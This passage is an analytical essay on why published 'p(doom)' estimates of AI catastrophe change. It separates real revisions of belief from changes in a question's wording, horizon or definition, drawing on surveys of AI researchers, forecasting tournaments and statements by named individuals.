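| | With the 2025 adjustment | With the 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 probabilities (37.5% unadjusted) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 2026 probabilities (42.2% unadjusted) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

The figure rose by 14 percentage points in total. Changing only the probabilities of the claims adds 0.4 points under the old adjustment and 1.9 under the new one. The changed probabilities therefore account for between 3% and 13% of the rise, depending on which change we make first, and the new adjustment accounts for the rest. Robins also says that most of the increase came from the adjustment.

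Only part of that change corrected an error. In 2025 he had told Shapira that he would weaken the factor based on AI company employees' calm if they began to signal worry. In 2026 he noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help slow frontier AI development. This gave him a reason to drop the factor that was separate from his earlier naivety. Removing only that factor from the old adjustment would have raised his figure from 3.8% to 6.3%.

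Robins had been counting the insiders' silence as evidence of safety, so he raised his estimate when they voiced alarm. Kokotajlo responded to similar news in the opposite way.

Robins's 17.42% is much less exact than it looks. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for a different event from his doom, though replacing it with their 2.4% for the period to 2100 would add less than a percentage point. The weight he gives the superforecasters matters far more. Robins says he gave them 80% the year before, and that weight would now produce 9.1%. He also concedes that the current 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight would give a p(doom) of about 5%.

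## What surveys show about the effect of wording

Robins explained his figures in enough detail for readers to separate the causes of the rise in his p(doom). Most people don't, and testing the effect of wording on one person is hard because someone who has just said 10% for extinction will remember that answer when asked about loss of control. Survey researchers can avoid this problem by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of a large group. The subsets should hold much the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the wording.

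### Three versions of one question

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. All had recently published in at least one of six leading AI venues. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and had about a quarter as many respondents.

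Each version began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. Each respondent saw only one version. In 2023 AI Impacts gave the general version to about half of the respondents and each of the others to about a quarter.

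| Cause named | Horizon | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "Future AI advances" | None | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

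A fourth wave followed in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answered criticisms of the method.

The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A journalist can therefore report the general risk as either 5% or 16% from the same answers.

Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median at 5%. This drop in the mean is about 1.7 times its standard error (a measure of how much such differences vary by chance), so it could easily be random. The researchers who answered may have expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

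### Why the narrower version scored higher

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. The mean was also higher, by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. The 2023 gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

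The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions. The highest share must belong to the loss-of-control version, since only that version had a median of 10%. A difference of at most about ten percentage points in that share was therefore enough to double the median.

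One possible reason is that a named cause makes a disaster easier to picture. Psychologists have found in other settings that adding a detail can make an event seem more likely, even though it can't make it more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The sentence is also ambiguous. Some researchers may have taken it to mean "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that extinction or disempowerment follows?" The answer to that is a conditional probability, which could correctly be higher than the general figure. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that any one researcher was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions.

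Grace cautiously concludes that the respondents as a group must put the general risk at 5% or more, because the median was at least that high whether respondents were asked about all time, the next century or one particular cause. That is fair, but the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control answers gives a minimum of 10%, while the researchers who answered the general question had a median of 5%. The survey therefore supports "at least 5%" for a typical AI researcher, but it doesn't show whether the right number is 5% or 10%.

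The question also combines literal extinction with disempowerment. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability was for each, and some respondents wrote in about outcomes other than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk", and the heading above these results in the original paper also mentions only extinction.

### A fourth question, and two trends

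Nearly every respondent also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

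That mean is surprisingly low. The question assumes that very capable AI will arrive, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, so the answers should have been about as high as those to the general question or higher. Instead, the mean was little more than half of 16.2%. The format is probably part of the reason, because people who have to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may leave less for the bad ones.

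The two questions also suggest different trends in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, which suggests a clear drop in concern, while the mean for the general extinction question barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The extinction question had only 149 answers in 2022, so that comparison could miss a real change of three or four points. The 2023 survey also added four venues, which makes both comparisons a little less reliable.

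Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and many p(doom) figures depend on those forecasts. In 2023, one group of researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A second group was asked about every *occupation*, and its combined forecast put the date at 2116. The two groups had slightly different instructions, but Grace and colleagues could not explain a gap of about 70 years between such similar milestones.

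The form of the question also affected the answers. Some researchers estimated the probability that machines would reach the first milestone by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were given probabilities and estimated the year for each, which implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Bengio's 20% depended on his timeline, so his total might have been different if an interviewer had asked him for a year instead of a probability.

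### From 0.12% to 30%

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has found a far larger effect than the AI Impacts surveys did. In 2022 it held a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute then brought together two groups that disagreed even more sharply: 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another.

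The study mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than philosophers usually do, counting only human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive with a working economy would not count.

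The participants also considered a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction caused by AI, the death of half of humanity because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

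The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the skeptics' on the first question but only a third higher on the second. A skeptic who answered the first question in one interview and the second in the next would go from 0.12% to 30%, and would appear to have changed their mind dramatically.

Since the second question has a longer horizon and a wider outcome, the medians don't show how much each contributed to the difference. The horizon must matter a good deal to the skeptics. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, almost the same as the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. One skeptic said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

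Robins's 2025 adjustment for superforecasters relied on the same 0.12%. His own estimate included permanent totalitarian rule. If he had compared it with the skeptics' 30% for a wider set of disasters, he would have had much less reason to lower it. That comparison would not have been exact either, because the 30% covers a thousand years.

The study also recorded a small change of belief on a fixed question, as the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Kokotajlo gave the same reason, among others, for lowering his own estimate that year.

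The group also considered whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would say that their probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 had halved. The median concerned participant thought this 20% likely and would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened. The question needs to specify the outcome and date. Shah's figure once halved only because he dropped a condition, and a forecaster who mistook that for good news would have lowered their own estimate for no reason.

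### How large a catastrophe has to be

In the 2022 tournament, the institute also asked about risks from all causes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. Widening the question from extinction to catastrophe roughly tripled the experts' answer and multiplied the superforecasters' by nine.

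Other definitions use an even lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. The researchers counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would qualify. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carried on as usual, but only five stayed above 10% if people adopted practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%.

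Wording about lost potential can have a similar effect without mentioning a disaster. In another survey, discussed in *existential risk from ai survey results*, one participant thought that questions about humanity achieving less than its maximum potential should get especially high answers, because people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly. Someone could give a high number to such a question while expecting almost everyone to live well.

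### Percentages and long odds

The institute's most extreme result concerns how people write down a small probability. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". Grace and colleagues report that the answers about AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

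The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which caused the fall. The lightning example may have been an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust too little. Or the "1-in-X" form may have let respondents express a tiny probability that they would otherwise have rounded up to 1% or 2%. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested testing this by giving one group rare events as percentages and another group common events, such as rolling a five, as "1 in 6". An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

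Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are inflated in this way. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably come across other small risks, also gave numbers that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. Both arguments seem sound for people who answer 5% or more.

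Interviewers nearly always ask for a percentage, so this effect probably explains few of the changes in well-known people's figures. It is a bigger problem for people who think the risk is tiny. Someone might say "less than 1%" on a podcast and later write "one in a million" in an essay. A table that recorded the first answer as 1% would then show a ten-thousandfold fall.

### One question before and after a talk

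When the wording stays fixed, a change in the answers must have some other cause. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour.

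The survey used the general question from AI Impacts but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". It also asked them to choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event, reported as 50%, and in the 60–80% range afterwards, reported as 70%.

That 20-point rise overstates the change, because the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. These counts would include a small change that crossed a boundary, such as from 59% to 61%, but miss a larger one within a range, such as from 41% to 59%.

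The same people answered the same question an hour apart, so the event itself very probably caused the rise. Some of the rise may not reflect a change of belief. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is deadly may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Still, among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their figure and nobody lowered theirs, which random variation would be unlikely to produce.

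The comparison with AI researchers is much weaker. The audience's starting median was ten times the researchers' 5%, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and they answered a different question more than two years later. Their question assumed that nobody intervenes, which could account for a large part of the gap. The answer ranges could add a little, since a researcher's answer of exactly 5% would go into the 5–20% range and count as 12.5%. Kestin and Soares could have measured the assumption's effect by leaving it out for a random half of the audience.

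### The same words put to 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models, five times at each available setting. He also asked for a range, a likely cause and a short explanation. The median figure was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

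Kauk thinks the figures probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and reflect how companies train their models. The models' agreement doesn't show that they are right or that they hold beliefs about the matter. It is also slightly exaggerated, because he averaged five answers for each model, while each researcher answered once.

Nearly half of the variation among single answers came from differences between runs of the same model with the same setting and wording. Averaging five runs removed most of this noise. A reader once suggested the same remedy to Christiano.

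Kauk can also use his question as a baseline. If he repeats it in a year with the same models and gets 20%, he can rule out the wording as the cause. If he gets 20% from new models, he will know that the newer systems produce higher figures, but not that any one model has changed. The AI Impacts waves have the same limitation because they track a population of researchers. The average could stay steady even if many individuals became more worried and as many became less worried.

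### Why a group's shift cannot convert one person's figure

These results aren't reliable conversion rates, for example for estimating someone's figure for a wider outcome by doubling their extinction figure, because the rates depend on who is answering. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the same change of question doubled the concerned group's median and multiplied the skeptics' by 250. In the tournament, going from extinction to catastrophe multiplied the superforecasters' median by nine, and applying that to Hinton's upper figure of 20% would give an impossible 180%.

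A group's median may shift by a different amount than any individual's answer. The AI Impacts median could have doubled because ten researchers in a hundred were sensitive to the mention of control, while the other ninety would have given the same answer to either version. We can't tell from the survey which type a particular speaker is. Someone like Christiano, who set out his probabilities side by side and checked how they overlapped, is presumably less easily swayed by a phrase than someone answering on stage.

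The few people who have answered two versions of the question also differ in how much their answers changed. When Christiano and Shah each excluded a kind of prevention from their estimates, Christiano's figure more than tripled and Shah's doubled.

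## How to tell a changed belief from a changed question

Surveys can't supply a conversion rate for one person, so anyone who wants to know whether Hinton or Amodei has changed their mind must work from what that person said. For any two statements by the same speaker, the comparison takes five steps:

1. Find the primary wording, meaning the recording, transcript or post, along with the question the speaker was answering.
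2. For each statement, write down the outcome, horizon, condition, causes and kind of estimate. Note also whether the number is a best guess, a range or a bound.
3. Mark as unknown whatever the speaker left out.
4. Translate both figures into probabilities of one event, using only numbers that the speaker has given.
5. If that is impossible, ask whether one fixed belief could have produced both statements. If it could, nobody has shown a revision.

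The original wording matters because people who quote a figure tend to add details the speaker left out. In the words TechRadar quoted, Christiano put no time limit on his 10–20% for AI takeover, but the article says the takeover would happen "eventually". The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", then quotes Hinton's figure of more than 50%. These are reasonable guesses at what the two men meant, but it is more accurate to record Christiano's time limit and Hinton's definition as "unknown".

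Some figures are only lower bounds, such as Hubinger's "above 10%". If someone who gave a lower bound later gives a higher number, that doesn't prove their estimate rose. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also worried that people who publish only the lowest number in their range leave readers with too low an impression.

Two of Hinton's statements show how the steps work. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported his figure in December 2024, and Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quoted his CBS interview from April 2025. He gave 10–20% both times.

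| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | AI takes control away from humans |
| Horizon | 30 years | Unknown |
| Condition | Unknown | Apparently none, since the event includes AI becoming much smarter than us |
| Causes | Unknown, beyond "AI" | AI acting on its own |
| Kind of estimate | Unknown | Unknown; he called it a "wild guess" |

Hinton didn't tell either interviewer how likely a takeover would be to kill everyone, so we can't convert one figure into the other. But he could easily have held the same belief in both interviews. If he thought a takeover was 18% likely and had a two-thirds chance of killing everyone within 30 years, he would put the chance of extinction at 12%, and both numbers fall within the 10% to 20% range he gave each time. He might equally have changed his mind between the interviews, because giving the same range for two different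 events doesn't show that his belief stayed the same.

Almost any two figures can be made to fit a single unchanged belief, so that belief has to be one the speaker might really have held. Christiano gave 22% for takeover in 2023 and 15% for the next three years in 2026. These figures fit together only if he had always expected most of the danger to come before 2030, and his forecasts in 2023 rule that out. Some pairs can't be reconciled at all, such as 10% for any existential catastrophe and later 20% for extinction, which is one kind of existential catastrophe.

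### Verdicts on the cases so far

In the table, "revision" means that the person's probability for roughly the same event changed. "Changed question" means that the numbers differ because they refer to different things. A case is "undecidable" if one belief could have produced both statements and nothing else the person said shows whether their belief changed.

| Person | Statements compared | Verdict | What decides it |
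|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 10–20% and 50% in one answer (2023) | Changed question | The 50% covers more causes |
| Christiano | 22% for takeover (2023); 15% within three years (2026) | Both | The horizon shrank, but his 2023 figures implied only about 3% by 2030 |
| Hinton | Above 50% and 10–20% in one answer (2024) | Changed question | Only the lower figure allows for other people's views |
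| Hinton | 10%, then 10–20% (December 2024) | Undecidable | The range includes the old figure, and he said "Not really" |
| Hinton | 10–20% in 30 years (2024); 10% in ten years (2026) | Undecidable | It looks like a rise, but he was judging someone else's number |
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023); 25% (2025) | Undecidable | He may have started counting economic harms |
| Bengio | 20% (2023); no figure (2026) | Undecidable | He declined to give a second number |
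| Shah | 10%, then 5% | Changed question | He dropped the condition that longtermists do nothing |
| Shah | 5%, then 9% | Revision | He kept the question and gave a reason |
| Legg | 5–50% (2011); the same range dated 2025 | Changed question | An online table left out the one-year limit and the conditions |
| Alexander | 33% (2023); 20% (2025) | Revision, probably | The event is nearly the same, and he had new reasons for hope |
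| Alexander | 20% (2025); 20% (2026) | Both | He came to expect a possible pause and included it, but rounding hid the effect |
| Hubinger | Above 10% within ten years; "by 2030" | Changed question | A newsletter shortened the horizon |
| Buterin | 10% (2023); 8–9% (2024) | Revision, small | He answered the same question and said he had moved |
| Buterin | 8–9% (2024); 12% (2025) | Undecidable | "Doom" may have changed its meaning |
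| Carlsmith | 5% (2021); above 10% (2022) | Revision | He kept the event and the end date |
| Carlsmith | Above 10% (2022); "double-digit" (2025) | Undecidable | The event widened, and neither figure has a clear upper limit |
| Kokotajlo | 85%, then 70% (2023) | Revision | He accepted the old figure and explained the fall |
| Kokotajlo | 70%, then 15% (2026) | Changed question | The 15% assumes that Plan A happens |
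| Aorou | 80%, then 20–40% (2022) | Changed question | "Doom" had covered any awful outcome and now meant extinction |
| Robins | 3.38% (2025); 17.42% (2026) | Revision | He now defers less to other people, and his own estimate rose a little |

Legg and Hubinger each made only one of the two statements in their rows. Other people produced the second by leaving out or changing part of the first.

How we classify several of the revisions depends more on the speaker's explanation than on the numbers. For example, without Kokotajlo's list of reasons, the row for his 85% and 70% would be marked "undecidable". Carlsmith's row is more certain because he had defined the event in writing.

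### How large a move is

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far someone has moved. Going from 50% to 54% is a slight adjustment, but going from 1% to 5% makes the event five times as likely. Ratios are also flawed, because they depend on whether one compares the chances of doom or the chances of avoiding it. When Kokotajlo went from 85% to 70%, his probability of doom fell by less than a fifth, but his probability of avoiding it doubled.

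The ratio of the odds is the same either way. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, this ratio is also the Bayes factor that Robins's multipliers were meant to supply. Someone who halves their odds of doom is therefore treating what they learned as twice as likely in a world that turns out safe as in one that ends in doom.

| Move | Percentage points | Odds before | Odds after | Factor |
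|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 33% to 20% | 13 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 2.0 |
| Carlsmith, 5% to 10% | 5 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 9 | 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo, 85% to 70% | 15 | 5.7 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.4 |
| Robins in one conversation, 3% to 8% | 5 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Christiano from one day to another, 33% to 66% | 33 | 1 to 2 | 1.9 to 1 | 3.9 |
| Robins over 14 months, 3.38% to 17.42% | 14 | 1 to 29 | 1 to 4.7 | 6.0 |

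Kokotajlo's estimate moved three times as many percentage points as Carlsmith's, but the two changes are close to the same size in odds. (Carlsmith's odds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 if he started from 7%.) When probabilities are small, a change of a few points can be a large change in odds. A reader of *My AI vibes are shifting* asked why the considerations it listed should take p(doom) from 5% to 1%. That drop is only four points, but it cuts the odds by a factor of 5.2, so the reader was right to want a fuller explanation.

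### Moves within ordinary variation

The factor of 3.9 in Christiano's row is his own example of how his answers vary from day to day, not a revision. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* similarly says that people's exact numbers may fluctuate with whatever they happen to be thinking about. By Christiano's standard, the changes in Alexander's, Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's figures are all unremarkable.

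A move of that size is weak evidence that the person's belief changed. Suppose a person whose belief stayed the same would give two answers this far apart 30% of the time, and a person whose belief changed would do so 60% of the time. Seeing the gap then doubles the odds that the belief changed, so a reader who thought a change was 50% likely would now think it 67% likely. If people with unchanged beliefs produced such a gap only 3% of the time, the same reader would end at about 95%.

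Christiano's spread doesn't apply to everyone, though. Carlsmith said in 2021 that his estimate drifted between about 1% and 10%, which is a factor of 11 in odds. Buterin presented a drop of one or two points, a factor of at most 1.3, as a real change. If his answers varied as much as Christiano's, he could hardly have noticed the drop. Kokotajlo called his own p(doom) unstable without giving a range, so we can't tell whether 85% and 70% were both normal answers for him.

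There is some evidence that these differences between people last. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin analyzed forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. People whose forecasts moved more than others' on one event tended to show the same pattern on other events. The right baseline for Kokotajlo is therefore how much Kokotajlo's own answers vary when the question stays the same and there is little news, but hardly anyone publishes that information.

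### What the passing of time does

A person's figure can also change because time has passed. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% for 2027–2031, 15% for 2032–2036, 15% for 2037–2041 and zero after that. Five years pass without a catastrophe, and the person learns nothing else. They drop the first 5% and divide the remaining figures by 0.95, the probability they had given to reaching the end of 2031 without a catastrophe.

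| Question | Answer at the end of 2026 | Answer at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by the end of 2036 | 20% | 16% |
| Catastrophe within ten years | 20% | 32% |
| Catastrophe at any time | 35% | 32% |

The figure for a fixed date falls because less time remains for the harm to happen. The figure for "within ten years" rises because the period has moved forward, losing five fairly safe years and gaining five dangerous ones. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.8, close to Carlsmith's doubling, even though the person's beliefs about AI haven't changed. Whether the ten-year figure rises or falls depends on when the person expects the danger. If they thought the critical years were 2027–2031, their figure would fall once those years were over. The period in Hubinger's "within the next decade" moves forward in the same way.

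Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory a little more likely, so a sensible observer's probability of a win rises slowly for weeks, but would drop to zero after one gaffe. Similarly, a probability of catastrophe by a fixed date should fall slowly as years pass without one. A long run of small falls in such a figure needn't mean that the person has become more hopeful about AI itself.

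A change in someone's timeline is a real change of belief. Someone who comes to expect superintelligence later should lower their probability that a catastrophe will happen by 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported in January that Kokotajlo was rethinking his timeline. But his 70% has no end date, so it didn't have to change, and he gave the same figure six months later.

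### Testing movement against uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin also devised a test of whether a person's changing probabilities are rational. The tester doesn't have to know what evidence the person saw. For a single yes-or-no event, the test compares two quantities:

- movement, the sum of the squared changes in the person's probability;
- the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

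For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average. If the probability goes from p to q in one step, the difference between them is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational person can't predict which way their belief will change next, so the average value of q is p, and the right-hand side averages zero. Carlsmith used the same principle to argue that people shouldn't be able to foresee becoming more alarmed about AI.

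Tossing a coin twice gives a simple example. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

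People who keep changing their minds without growing more certain are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. In one group of 3,000 forecasters, estimates moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified.

The public record of p(doom) figures is far too thin for this test. If Christiano said 50%, 66% and 33% on successive days, his movement would be about 0.13 and his uncertainty would fall by only 0.03, but a sequence that short can easily show such a gap by luck. Under one limit that Augenblick and Rabin proved, rational updating can be rejected with 95% confidence for a person who starts at 50% once movement exceeds 2.69, which would take about 25 swings between 33% and 66%. They suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31, or about 12 swings. For their main test, which pools many forecasts, they advise a total movement of at least 3. The revisions by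 Alexander, Carlsmith, Kokotajlo, Robins and Shah in the table of verdicts add up to a movement of about 0.06.

More figures wouldn't help if the question kept changing, because the equality holds only for one fixed event. Suppose a person's beliefs never change, and they put takeover at 30% if someone builds AGI, and extinction by 2036 at 6%. If three successive interviewers ask about takeover, extinction and takeover again, the recorded movement is 0.24² + 0.24², or about 0.12, while the recorded uncertainty ends where it began. After enough interviews, the test would classify this consistent person as irrational. Augenblick and Rabin show that random reporting errors push the result in the same direction.

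A drifting definition can also hide a real change in belief, as it may have done with Amodei's steady 25%. Anyone applying the test must therefore first establish whether the question stayed the same, which the test can't show.

### Whether to drop the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argues that people trying to reduce the danger should stop using the expression entirely. King would name the exact event when speaking to people comfortable with probability, and would use ordinary language about gambling on an unproven technology with everyone else.

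In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute calls the concept of p(doom) "badly misleading", mainly because the outcome depends on what people choose to do, rather than because the term is ambiguous. He grew frustrated at repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own choices didn't matter. The usual reply is that people sensibly ask whether their country will win a war or whether an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals, and those outcomes depend on choices too. I find that convincing for an onlooker such as Alexander, whose choices barely affect the number, but less convincing for Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Separate probabilities from him for catastrophe if Anthropic and its rivals slow down, and if they don't, would be more informative than a single figure that averages over his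 own decisions.

Nielsen also sees few people changing their minds about anything big in this debate. He suspects that friends' opinions are more likely than evidence to change their minds, and thinks this is often a sensible response to weak arguments on both sides. If he is right, even a well-documented revision may reflect the opinions of someone's friends more than evidence about AI.

Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He points out that people often use forecasts as small talk or to get attention, and that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer, for example, once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking hard about whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it. Harford likes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook partly because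 it also covers smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe those disasters, which may offer clues to the larger risks, though perhaps very few if a takeover would come without a run of smaller disasters first.

The Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt calculated that roughly 36 of every 100 children would die before their sixth birthday, and anyone could check his sum from the same records. No such records exist for human extinction, as defenders of the term accept. *What is "p(doom)"?* describes a figure of 20% as a degree of belief, like a willingness to bet at 4 to 1 against a team that has never met its opponent.

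One reason to keep using p(doom), even undefined, is that the words people would use instead can be less informative. Someone who calls themselves optimistic might mean a p(doom) below 1% or below 20%. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for hers, she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. The odds at 20% are about 25 times the odds at 1%, whereas for the person who could truthfully say either 6% or 30% without changing their beliefs, the odds differ by a factor of less than 7.

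Critics can answer that a vague word is at least obviously vague. People who hear "optimistic" know they have learned little and may ask for more, as Khan's interviewer did, whereas 15% sounds like a complete answer. Robins replies, correctly, that a word with several meanings can still be useful if speakers say which one they intend, but many of the speakers in the table didn't.

Ranges are a possible compromise. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends them for people who can't justify a precise figure, and they would also give readers some idea of how much each person's estimate ordinarily varies. But they can become too wide to be informative. In the interview that Fortune covered, Hinton said nearly all experts could agree that the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%.

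Instead of asking for p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. Readers of his proposal wanted to know whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%. Answering the second question means giving a probability again. Another reader would ask people what would change their figure instead of asking for the figure itself. That seems to me the most useful suggestion for following one person over time, because someone who has said in advance what would change their figure can't so easily find a reason for the change afterwards.

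The remaining option is to publish several figures, each for a defined event. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and perhaps 8% for AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two don't overlap, the total is 10.6%. A reader who saw only the 2.6% and later heard "about 10%" from the same person would think that person's estimate of the risk had roughly quadrupled.

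Separate figures for different outcomes can also show changes that a single p(doom) misses. Robins divides the futures without doom into narrow escapes and safe passages. Between 2025 and 2026, his unadjusted p(doom) rose by less than five points, while narrow escapes doubled from 7.28% to 14.58% and safe passages fell from 55.18% to 43.20%. The 12-point drop in safe passages reflects his growing unease better than the rise in p(doom) does.

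A p(doom) figure also needs a definition before people can safely use it in calculations. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation works because he specified extinction. If a p(doom) included disempowerment, nobody could say how many lives the same reduction would save.

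However, few people will recite eight numbers on stage, and a long list can look more exact than the thinking behind it. Reporters may also keep quoting a single number, as they did with Christiano's 50% after he had published the rest. An interviewer with time for only one figure could still ask for the probability of a named outcome by a named year, say whether to assume that AGI arrives, and use the same wording next time.
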